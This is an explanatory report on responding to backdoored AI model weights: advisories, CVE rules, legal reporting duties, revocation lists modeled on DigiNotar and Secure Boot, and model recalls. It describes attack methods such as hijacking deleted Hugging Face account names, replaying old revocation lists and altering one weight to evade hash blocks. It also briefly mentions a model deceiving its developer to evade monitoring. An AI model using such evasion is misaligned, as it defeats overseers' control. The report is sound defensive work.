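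The advisory should state that a file with a different hash may still be affected. It should also list the system prompt, number format and software the developer used in its tests. Otherwise a user with different settings could fail to reproduce the behavior and wrongly conclude that their copy is safe.

A developer will be most tempted to leave out the "not checked" part. Without it, readers may assume that somebody tested the compressed versions.

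An attacker could use a fake advisory to trick users into replacing a good model with a malicious one. The developer should sign the real advisory with a key the intruder couldn't have reached and post it somewhere users already know.

### Model flaws in the CVE system

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list gives each publicly known security flaw an ID, so people know they are discussing the same one. The xz backdoor, for example, is CVE-2024-3094. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the IDs, and the authority for a product is often its vendor.

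NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most flaws people attribute to models belong to the software around them. If someone extracts private data by sending a model unlimited queries, the application should have limited the queries. Nearly every model is open to such attacks, so a CVE ID would give users nothing specific to fix. NVIDIA allows one narrow exception, for deliberately backdoored weights, because they are a particular file that people can identify and track. Even then, it thinks checking where files come from will often work better.

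The CVE program's working group on AI similarly told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

Backdoored weights may qualify for a CVE ID under the current rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on August 25, 2026, allow an authority to treat a product that someone has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. They forbid it from assigning or refusing an ID solely because the technology is AI. The authority should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. A record can also list a product as "unknown" instead of affected, which suits a descendant model that nobody has tested.

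A confirmed backdoor in a released model could therefore probably get an ID, but a vague suspicion probably couldn't, because the authority needs reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists. If the authority can't decide, the rules tell it to lean toward assigning an ID. Models that were never publicly available shouldn't get one.

The rules for assigning IDs fit descendant models less well. Products that share vulnerable code must share an ID, but the authority should assign separate IDs if it isn't sure the code is shared. Weights aren't code in the usual sense, and a descendant's ancestry may be uncertain, so a literal reading of the rules could produce hundreds of IDs for one attack. A single ID for the implanted behavior, with every known descendant listed under it, would be more useful.

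### When the developer is the suspect

Coordinated disclosure normally begins with a private message to the vendor. That could be a mistake if an executive ordered the tampering or the security team took part in it. The reporter may then have to bypass the vendor, as Freund did with the xz backdoor.

CERT/CC says a reporter who has reason to distrust a vendor can ask a coordinator to act as a neutral third party or to pass on the report anonymously. The reporter can also publish. The vendor can't block a CVE ID for a public flaw. It gets the first chance to assign one, but if it declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the CVE program must decide.

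People who want to report an AI flaw anonymously have few options. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. Anthropic's system covers only Anthropic's own systems, and the AI Incident Database doesn't coordinate a response with other organizations. The third, CERT/CC, accepts reports about any company's systems and coordinates with other organizations.

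California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It may not protect engineers in other jobs, or those who suspect a backdoor that poses a lesser danger.

Outside researchers face a different obstacle, since a company may accuse them of breaking its terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, company programs that accept all kinds of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a center that passes reports to everyone affected. Under such a system, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3" and a government agency to those tagged with cybersecurity impacts (*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025).

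FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations and designed a form that sorts the report early and then shows only the relevant questions. The existing forms they studied had between 7 and 53 fields, and most collected little about the system beyond the model's name. Developers said they also needed to know the model's version and how the reporter had accessed it, for example through a website or another company's coding tool.

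The new form can send one report to several developers and coordinators at once. This saves time, but when the report is about a backdoor, it also spreads the trigger more widely, which makes a leak more likely. Reporters can instead download the finished report and send it themselves. If the trigger works, the safer choice is to do this and send the trigger phrase in a separate encrypted message.

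### Sharing with competitors and government

The most relevant channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, dangerous capabilities, and threats involving unauthorized access to frontier models or manipulation of them. The last category includes tampered weights. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of how the agreement works in practice unclear. It also found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information.

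The institute also looked for companies' promises to notify governments. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protection than its basic safety level, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information about models that posed serious unaddressed risks to the public. Both promises depend on a model's capabilities, so the compromise of a model with ordinary abilities might trigger neither.

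In the United States, CISA (2025) has a voluntary playbook for exchanging information about AI security with companies and foreign partners. The government also plans an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the White House called for in July 2025. It would be modeled on the centers through which banks and other industries share warnings. In February 2026, a senior CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A developer's response plan shouldn't depend on the center yet.

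The center may not include the right companies even if it opens. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the White House plan focuses on critical industries that use AI, such as power and finance, rather than the companies that develop it. They want frontier developers, cloud companies and intelligence agencies to be members. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* favors using the existing centers. These already have members and procedures that would help spread a warning quickly, but a center for hospitals or banks probably has few people who can interpret evidence of poisoned training data.

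Competitors also worry that sharing information could break antitrust law. Banerjee and Aarne warn that existing protections don't necessarily cover machine learning attacks such as poisoning, and want the government to create an explicit exemption. The main US protection for sharing ordinary cyber threat information is a 2015 law that Congress has been renewing for short periods. FDD (2026) reported that one extension ran to January 30, 2026, and that a House package would have extended the law to September 30. Before an incident, lawyers should check which protections are in force, because companies will hesitate to share anything while they wait for an answer.

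For now, the most dependable arrangement is probably to keep a list of named security contacts at other developers, large model hosts, CERT/CC and CISA, and to test it a few times a year. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had a 24-hour procedure for reaching government agencies, which is sensible for any large developer to have.

### Legal duties to report

Most of the new AI laws define an incident by the harm it causes, so a developer with good evidence of a backdoor in a released model may have no duty under them to report it. The table covers the main rules for large developers as of December 2026, plus New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

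| Rule | What triggers a report | To whom and by when | Suspected backdoor, no proven harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | Probably not |
| EU general-purpose AI code, for companies that signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; 5 days for a serious breach, 2 to 15 days for other incidents | Probably yes if it involved a serious break-in; probably not if it came from poisoned web pages |
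| EU Cyber Resilience Act, for software and devices sold in the EU | A flaw that attackers are using, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | A national cybersecurity response team and the EU agency ENISA; 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Often yes if an attacker tampered with a covered product |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | Usually not |
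| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident as the act defines it | The state, 72 hours | Probably not, unless it meets that definition |

The EU code adds the most to the AI Act's basic reporting duty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says that signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Filing a report doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

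The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties, which have applied since September 11, 2026, come closest to covering a backdoor that hasn't hurt anyone. An incident counts as severe if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. A backdoor in a coding agent that customers install would likely qualify. However, the act often doesn't cover purely hosted services, and lawyers could argue about whether a file of weights on its own counts as software.

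SB 53 covers unauthorized changes to model weights only if they result in death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that hid a secret loyalty from the developer's monitors might qualify. A backdoor that makes a model insert flaws into code usually wouldn't, however many companies used the model.

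Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect in January 2027. Developers should check its definition of an incident and its reporting deadline separately, because small differences in how a law describes harm can determine whether a suspected backdoor counts as an incident.

China's emergency guidelines for generative AI, updated in September 2025, list model tampering and backdoors among the incidents they cover, according to Zhang and colleagues.

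Reporting deadlines usually run from when the developer learns of an incident, which is hard to date when a suspicion grows over several weeks. The incident commander should record when the first alarm came in, when investigators considered tampering likely and when they reproduced the behavior. If it isn't clear whether a deadline is already running, it is usually safer to send a short report early and state the uncertainty than to send a complete report late.

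## Revoking trust in weights already distributed

An advisory helps only the people who read it, but software can read a revocation and refuse the file automatically. Web browsers, computer firmware and package managers have used revocation for years, with mixed results, while the tools that load model weights have barely started to use it.

### How a browser learns that a certificate is bad

A certificate authority checks who controls a website and signs a certificate linking the site's name to its public key. Browsers accept the certificate until it expires. If someone steals the matching private key, they can impersonate the site, so the authority needs a way to cancel the certificate early.

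The older way to revoke certificates is a certificate revocation list, which contains the serial numbers of those an authority has canceled. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports about 3,000 such lists totaling 300 MB, which is too much for every browser to download each day. Browsers therefore began checking one certificate at a time with the authority, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The authority returns a signed answer that is valid for a few days.

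OCSP reveals to the authority which sites a person visits, and it is slow. ImperialViolet (2012), a blog by an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, reported that the average check took nearly a second. The harder problem is whether to accept a certificate when no answer arrives. Rejecting it is called hard-fail, and accepting it is called soft-fail. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) explains why browsers chose soft-fail. Status servers are sometimes unreachable, and the login pages of hotel Wi-Fi networks often block them. Under hard-fail, an attacker could also take down many websites by overloading one authority's server.

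But soft-fail does little against an attacker who impersonates a website. Such an attacker must already be intercepting the victim's traffic, and can usually block the status check too.

The 2014 post makes an exception for signed programs and documents. Someone who emails a malicious program usually can't control the recipient's internet connection, so a soft-fail check still helps. Someone who poisoned a model months before its release usually can't control the user's connection either, so soft-fail should work better for weights than it did for websites, except against an attacker who also controls the user's network.

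Browsers can avoid online checks by keeping a list of revoked certificates on the user's computer. Chrome downloads a hand-picked list of about 35,000 revocations, around 1% of the total. Its engineers had hoped to receive only the revocations that mattered for security, but about half of all revocations come without a stated reason.

A revocation list for weights files probably doesn't need the compact format that Firefox uses for certificates, since a million SHA-256 hashes take up only 32 MB. Firefox's system, CRLite, covers every revoked certificate in the public logs with about 300 kB of downloads a day. It stores a filter, a compact table that matches every revoked certificate but also some valid ones. A second filter corrects these mistakes, which Mozilla can find in advance because the logs also show the valid certificates. This method would work less well for weights because nobody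 has a complete list of the world's weights files.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. According to *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder got into DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, and issued the first fraudulent certificate on July 10.

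The certificate authority DigiNotar noticed the breach on July 19, after staff repaired a broken automatic test that compared issued certificates with the company's records. It revoked 128 certificates immediately and 204 more by July 27 (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*). On July 28 it found that a computer in Iran had checked the status of one of them. DigiNotar still believed it had contained the breach and hadn't told Mozilla.

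DigiNotar had missed a certificate that was valid for every Google subdomain. In August, someone used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran. On August 28, a Gmail user there posted a warning from Chrome, which made an extra check on Google's own certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. By then, browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, had checked it with DigiNotar's server. The attacker hadn't needed to block those checks, because DigiNotar didn't know it needed to revoke the certificate.

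DigiNotar had no record of the certificate's serial number. As was normal at the time, its status server returned "good" for any number that hadn't been revoked, including numbers missing from its records. On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for any certificate not on a list of those known to be valid.

Fox-IT eventually identified 531 fraudulent certificates but couldn't rule out others. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with logs stored on them. The software might also have allowed fraudulent certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Revoking only the identified certificates could have left others in use, so browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether.

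Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains why Mozilla stopped trusting the certificate authority DigiNotar. DigiNotar hadn't told Mozilla about its breach, although some of the fraudulent certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Nobody knew how many fraudulent certificates there were, and attackers were already using them. Earlier that year, another authority, Comodo, had reported a breach immediately, and Mozilla had blocked only the certificates involved.

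Mozilla first removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted authorities, but DigiNotar's certificates could still have passed if another authority had also vouched for it. Mozilla therefore released a second update that explicitly distrusted DigiNotar (*Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates*, Mozilla, 2011). A developer revoking weights has a similar problem, because anyone can sign the same bad file under another name. The developer should revoke the file's hash as well as the signature.

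The removal also hurt innocent people. Dutch government computers used DigiNotar certificates to communicate automatically, and the responsible minister warned that withdrawing them at once could block that traffic, CIO reported. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request, according to *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011). DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20.

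If an intruder used a developer's signing account and could also alter its records, the developer would be in DigiNotar's position. It might have to revoke every signature made since the intrusion began. A tamper-evident signing log such as Sigstore's would help a lot because it dates each signature, so the developer could keep signatures from before the intrusion valid.

### Letting trust expire

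Certificate authorities have recently moved away from online status checks. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025, mainly to protect privacy. The service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Twenty-five certificate issuers and all four browser makers that took part voted in favor, five issuers abstained, and nobody voted against. The limit fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, according to DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*, and will fall to 100 days a year later, according to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last 160 hours, as McPherrin (2026) describes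 in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*.

The forum's main argument about revocation is that it depends on several parties acting correctly, whereas a browser can enforce an expiry date by itself. If a thief is equally likely to steal a key at any point in a certificate's life, the stolen key works for half that lifetime on average, which is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, about 24 days for a 47-day one, and 80 hours for Let's Encrypt's shortest-lived one.

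A developer could give hosting partners a signed permission that expires after 30 days unless the developer renews it. If the developer stopped renewing permissions after an incident, a partner that missed the warning would keep running the model for another 15 days on average. This would suit companies that host a model under contract. It would work poorly for open-weight models, because every copy would stop working if the developer went out of business, and users could remove the check.

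### Revocations that stop computers from starting

Secure Boot is a feature of PC firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. It allows only signed software to start the computer. The firmware stores a list of trusted certificates and a list of forbidden certificates and individual files.

A malicious program called BlackLotus got around Secure Boot by installing an old version of the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows. The old version had a known flaw but still had a valid Microsoft signature. To stop the attack, Microsoft had to revoke the old version.

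Revoking an old Windows boot manager is risky because a computer that receives the revocation before it has the new boot manager won't start. Recovery drives and network servers that still carry the old version also stop working. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) warns that the change can't be undone while Secure Boot is in use, even by reformatting the disk.

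Microsoft released its first fix for vulnerable Windows boot managers in May 2023 but left it switched off. The fix blocked boot managers individually or by version number. *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* (Ogbuanya, 2024) reports that Microsoft then found several ways around it. In April 2024, Microsoft switched to revoking the certificate that had signed every earlier Windows boot manager.

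The new procedure has four steps, and Windows blocks attempts to do them out of order. The computer first receives a new trusted certificate, then a boot manager signed with it, and then the revocation of the old certificate. Finally, the firmware stores a minimum version number, and the new boot manager won't run if its own number is lower. Certain HP computers and VMware virtual machines still needed fixes from their makers before starting the procedure. Microsoft said it wouldn't make the revocation compulsory before January 2026, so it was optional for more than two and a half years.

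The certificates used to deliver revocations can expire. The original Secure Boot certificates began expiring in June 2026. Computers without the replacements still start, but they can't receive new revocation lists, as Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains. Anyone who runs a revocation list for model weights will need to replace its signing keys well before they expire.

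Secure Boot also suggests having a replacement ready before blocking something people depend on. That may be impossible for weights, so a revocation list could include an intermediate status that lets a model keep answering questions but cuts off its access to tools and passwords.

### Package registries and replayed lists

Package registries usually let publishers either discourage installation of a release or remove it. On PyPI, the main registry for Python, a publisher can "yank" a release, which makes the standard installer skip it unless a user requests that exact version. On npm, a publisher can deprecate a version, which shows a warning during installation. Registries delete malicious packages, and npm often leaves a harmless placeholder under the name so that nobody else can take it.

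Deletion can also cause damage. In 2016, a programmer removed an 11-line package called left-pad from npm, which broke the builds of thousands of projects that depended on it.

An attacker who can't forge a signed revocation list may still be able to replay an old one, signed before the revocation. The Update Framework, an open design for secure software updates, prevents this with version numbers and expiry dates. The software rejects any list with a lower version number than the last one it accepted. A separate small file identifies the latest list and expires quickly, often within a day.

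Suppose list 41 allows model M and list 42 revokes it. A computer that has seen list 42 will reject list 41. A newly installed computer hasn't seen either, so an attacker who controls its connection could give it list 41. If each list expires after one day, the attacker could do this for at most a day after list 42 came out, provided the computer's clock is right.

The framework also lets the operators require signatures from several key holders, such as three out of five, on the file that lists trusted keys. Stealing one key holder's key then isn't enough to take over the system.

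### What model hubs and loaders check

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code and shows warnings on a model's page. Hugging Face or the publisher can also remove the model. The safetensors format, now common for sharing weights, stores numbers without any code that could run during loading. Neither the scan nor the format detects behavior implanted in the weights.

Developers can sign weights with tools such as OpenSSF's, but users generally have to verify the signature in a separate step. No widely used loader is known to check a list of revoked weights. If a hub removes a model, a company that has saved a copy can keep loading it without seeing a warning.

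Removal can even let an attacker substitute another model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this can happen on Hugging Face. Programs usually request a model by its publisher and name, such as DentalAI/toothfAIry in Unit 42's invented example. If DentalAI deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model at the same address. Programs that request the model by name will then download the attacker's version.

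The attack is harder to notice if the publisher first transferred the model to another account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the publisher later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model replaces the redirect.

Unit 42 found models on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry whose publishers had deleted their accounts. It registered one of the deleted account names for each service and used it to upload a model containing code that connected back to Unit 42's computers. When the services deployed the models, Unit 42 gained access to the environments running them. It also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on account names an attacker could register. The tests used malicious code, but an attacker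 could distribute backdoored weights the same way.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 advises users to request an exact revision of a model instead of just its name, or to keep their own checked copy. These precautions stop an attacker from substituting a new file, but they also keep the user on the chosen revision if it was already compromised.

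A developer that withdraws a model after an incident should keep its account and leave a page under the old name explaining what happened. A revocation list shouldn't rely on names, because the same name can refer to a bad file one month and a good one the next.

### A possible revocation list for weights

The invented entries below are for the compromised model M and two models made from it. The hashes show only the first eight digits.

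| Model | Hash | Status | Reason | What the loader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, version 1.2 | 9b41c7e2 | Revoked | Backdoor reproduced | Refuses to load it |
| M-law | 5d0c83aa | Revoked | Same trigger works | Refuses to load it |
| M-small | e17b64f0 | Suspect for 30 days | Made from M; trigger failed in tests | Loads it without tools and alerts the operator |

A developer should be able to revoke any file it originally signed. It should sign its revocation list with a different key from the one it uses for releases, and at least two people should have to approve each entry. M-law belongs to another company, so M's developer could mark it as suspect but would need that company or a coordinator such as CERT/CC to revoke it. A coordinator is also needed if the developer has closed or is under suspicion. The people running a loader would choose which revocation lists it follows.

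Each entry in the list needs the hashes of the files that changed. In the earlier example with three shards, the list should contain only the hash of the altered shard, 18ac3e73, because the other two also belong to the clean original and blocking them would block it too. A hash of the whole folder would not be enough, since adding one harmless file would change that hash and a loader would no longer recognize the altered weights.

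Every entry should also give a reason, so that operators can tell a confirmed backdoor from a routine replacement.

The loader should check the revocation list when it downloads a model, each time it starts the model and, because some servers go months without restarting, once a day while the model runs. Hashing a large model is slow, so the loader could do it once and save the result where other programs can't change it. Comparing saved hashes with a new list takes a fraction of a second.

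If the loader can't download a new revocation list, it should use the last valid one. A file that isn't on the revocation list may still be bad, as DigiNotar's "good" answers showed. An organization using a model for sensitive work should therefore accept only files whose hashes are on its own approved list, and remove hashes from that list when they appear on the revocation list.

Staff can bring a new list to an offline computer on a USB drive, and the loader can check its signature and number as usual. It is harder to decide what the system should do if its list expires before a new one arrives. A coding agent with access to live systems might stop after seven days, while a chatbot without tools could keep running and alert its operator. A model that helps run hospital equipment should keep working until staff have a safe alternative, because a sudden shutdown may be more dangerous than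 an outdated list. In each case, the alert should go to a specific person, because few people read routine server logs.

### Why a small change defeats a hash

Suppose a model has a single weight, $w$, which it multiplies by its input. Its file contains only the digits after the decimal point, so 123456 means $w = 0.123456$. Each hash below is the first eight digits of a real SHA-256 value.

| Version | File contents | Output for an input of 10 | Hash |
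|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 123456 | 1.23456 | 8d969eef |
| Exact copy with a new name | 123456 | 1.23456 | 8d969eef |
| Weight reduced by 0.000006 | 12345 | 1.2345 | 5994471a |
| Weight rounded to three decimal places | 123 | 1.23 | a665a459 |

Renaming the file doesn't change its hash, but changing the weight slightly or rounding it, as compression does, gives a completely different hash even though the output is almost the same. Someone could change one of a real model's billions of weights without noticeably affecting a backdoor, and a list containing only the original hash would miss the new file.

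The developer can cover some of these versions in advance by running the common compression tools on the bad model with their standard settings and adding the resulting hashes to the list. With 20 settings and five versions of each tool, that adds 100 hashes per file. This would catch many copies compressed in the usual way, but not fine-tuned models or files deliberately altered to avoid the list.

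### Blocking by hash, lineage or similarity

A loader could also refuse models whose records show they came from the compromised model, or whose weights look similar to that model's weights. Both methods find more descendants than hashes do, but they make more mistakes.

| Method | What it misses | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Any altered copy | Almost nothing, if the entries are correct |
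| Lineage | Models with missing or false records | Descendants that didn't inherit the behavior |
| Similarity | Models with other starting weights that learned from the bad model's outputs | Clean relatives, including earlier checkpoints and repaired versions |

After an incident, a loader that blocks every model with weights similar to M's could also block M's replacement. The best replacement may be an older checkpoint or a repaired copy, and both will probably have weights very close to M's.

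Even a good similarity test will also produce many false matches when it searches a large hub for a few hundred models. Suppose that 500 of the 441,895 text generators on Hugging Face are copies or descendants of M. A test that finds 95% of them will flag 475. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it will add about 2,207 unrelated models, and fewer than one in five of the flagged models will be related to M. These error rates are invented for illustration.

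It makes more sense for the hub to run the similarity search and for loaders to block by hash. If investigators know the trigger, the hub could test all 2,682 flagged models with 100 prompts each, about 268,000 in total. It could then add the hashes of the models in which the trigger works to the blocklist. Lineage records would help the hub decide which models to test first and whom to contact.

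Microsoft first blocked individual boot managers in Secure Boot, but attackers could get around those blocks, so it ended up revoking the certificate behind all of them. A developer that keeps finding altered files signed by one stolen account may likewise have to revoke everything the account signed, so that option is worth keeping available. Before doing so, the developer should sign the good models again with a new account, so that users have something to switch to.

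### Abuse, mistakes and outages

A list that can stop a model on thousands of computers gives its signers a lot of power. A government could press them to block a model it dislikes. A company could revoke an old model to push customers toward a more expensive one.

In 2011, a commenter on Mozilla's announcement raised a similar objection, complaining that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner and that DigiNotar's innocent customers would suffer. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. That answer is reasonable when people have several browsers to choose from, but it would be weaker if most open-weight models came from one hub and most loaders followed that hub's list.

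Governments influenced the response to DigiNotar by asking for less revocation. Mozilla initially exempted the Dutch government's certificates because the government's security team believed they were safe. The government withdrew that assessment within days, and Mozilla dropped the exemption. Microsoft's one-week delay of its update was better justified because officials needed time to replace certificates and Dutch users could still install the update by hand.

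Someone who stole the revocation list's signing keys could revoke every popular model at once. Requiring signatures from several organizations, particularly for entries that affect many files, would make this much harder. It would also slow down urgent revocations, so the list could let a single organization mark a file as suspect for a day or two while the others review the evidence.

Outages are easier to deal with. Website owners could make status checks compulsory, but few wanted their sites to depend on a server they didn't control, as Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*. A loader that keeps its own copy of the list can continue through a short outage. If it allows 30 days without an updated list before it stops a model, an attacker would have to keep every source of the list offline for that long to block the model.

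The signers should be allowed to revoke weights only on evidence of compromise, not because of the content of a model's outputs or who made it. They should publish every revocation and its reason in a log that they can't edit without detection. The publisher of a blocked model should be able to appeal to someone who didn't sign the revocation. Operators should also be able to override a block if they record why. Overrides will leave some compromised models running, but without them many operators would probably turn off the check.

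With those limits, a voluntary list would be worth having. It would catch unaltered copies that people are running only because they missed the warning, with little inconvenience to anyone else. A compulsory list under a single authority would be much harder to justify, because it would be far more open to abuse and anyone determined to run a revoked model could still change one weight or use a loader without the check.

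## What recalling a model involves

Widely used loaders don't appear to check revocation lists, so taking a model out of service depends on people. Someone has to decide that it should stop running, reach everyone who runs it and confirm that they have stopped.

### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online copy, defines recall as any measure that aims to get an AI system back from the organizations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system from reaching the market. Both definitions remain in the amended Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*).

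Deleting an open-weight model's download page is only a withdrawal, while switching off a hosted model's servers is both a withdrawal and a recall.

The definitions are based on what a measure aims to do, so a developer that emails every known user of an open-weight model asking them to stop using it has arguably carried out a recall, even if they all ignore the email. A regulator that wants more than an attempt should ask for a result it can check, such as proof that the 50 largest users have stopped using the model.

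Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, but not for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Lawyers would probably apply the definition of recall for systems to models.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. A recall doesn't have to meet that condition, only to be necessary and appropriate. This could matter for a suspected backdoor, because an evaluation may miss it. Before the Commission makes any request, its AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding.

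The EU AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, including fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover, but the European Commission says the office prefers to start with technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A developer with a compromised model will probably have to act long before the Commission does.

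Article 93 covers models that companies give away, because the Act counts free supply in the course of business as putting a model on the market. But the article lets the Commission address its request only to the provider, not to others who run downloaded copies, such as a hospital.

### Recalls of cars and medical devices

| | US vehicles | US medical devices | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
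| Severity | No formal classes, but some notices tell owners not to drive | Class I, II or III | No agreed classes |
| Notice | Letters to registered owners | Notices to distributors, hospitals and sometimes patients | An advisory, which may miss unknown users |
| Remedy | Free repair, replacement or refund | Repair, new instructions, monitoring or removal | Another model at first, and a repaired one possibly months later |
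| Completion | Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of vehicles repaired | The company checks whether customers received the notice and acted | Measurable on known servers, unknown for downloads |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts a recall in Class I if using the device could well cause serious injury or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers products unlikely to hurt anyone. China's 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI have four severity levels, according to Zhang and colleagues.

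Classes like these would help with recalling model weights, because the same backdoor can be far more dangerous in one product than in another. A backdoor that makes a model insert security flaws is a Class I problem in an agent that maintains hospital software and perhaps a Class III problem in a chatbot that writes birthday poems.

A medical recall also has a depth, which is how far down the supply chain it goes. A recall of weights needs one too, since it might stop at hosting companies or continue to their customers and the owners of models derived from the weights.

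Recalled products sometimes stay in use. In 2017, the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the US because a nearby hacker could have changed their settings. Doctors updated the software during a visit, and the FDA advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution, because surgery has its own risks. Likewise, if hospital staff rely on a model, restricting it may be safer than removing it.

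A developer recalling a model has no registry of who holds copies of the weights. Car makers can use registration records to find owners and offer them a free repair, yet a quarter or more of recalled vehicles never get the repair. Replacing a model file is easier than driving to a dealer, but a company that has built a product on the model may have months of work to do.

### Limiting, rolling back or shutting down a hosted model

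*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of how a developer could restrict a model after release. It deals with models that turn out to be dangerous or that people misuse, and it assumes that the developer still controls access. The right-hand column below covers how well its five kinds of restriction would work against implanted behavior.

| Restriction | Examples | Against implanted behavior |
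|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some accounts, or serve only an approved list | Weak if an approved customer is the target |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Weak, since one message may be enough |
| Capabilities or features | Filter outputs, reset long sessions, limit autonomy | Filters help only if investigators know the behavior |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off tools | Often good, because it limits damage without anyone knowing the trigger |
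| Shutdown | Pull the model, cut the power, destroy the weights | Stops the hosted model, but destroying the weights also destroys evidence |

Limiting access to an approved list of accounts keeps the model running for hospitals and power companies. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company considers this but decides against it because attackers could break into the approved accounts. If the model has a backdoor, attackers may not need to break into an account. For example, if a hospital's model reads incoming email, an attacker can send the trigger in a message.

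O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree in advance on a fallback, which could be an earlier model, ordinary software or people doing the work by hand. Rolling back to an earlier model is usually the least disruptive. But the earlier model may contain the same implant, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to pull several versions if it isn't clear that rolling back would help. If the weights are suspect, the fallback should be a model the developer has classed as clear, or one from another company. Customers should test it before an incident, since their prompts may not work well on it.

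Someone must also be available to make the decision. In another hypothetical case, an automatic limit restricts access when more than 3% of users' ratings are negative. The trouble continues, and by 5 a.m. the security team's leader has worked out that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the response plan and orders a full shutdown. The paper also describes Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker could pull to stop the production line. A developer could let any on-call engineer cut off a model's tools for an hour and leave longer suspensions to the incident commander.

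A developer whose contracts promise customers minimum uptime may feel pressure to bring a dangerous model back early, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest including an exception for emergencies and refunds agreed in advance. They also worry that careful companies will lose customers to less careful competitors, and mention a shared insurance fund, like those shipowners use, to cover part of the loss.

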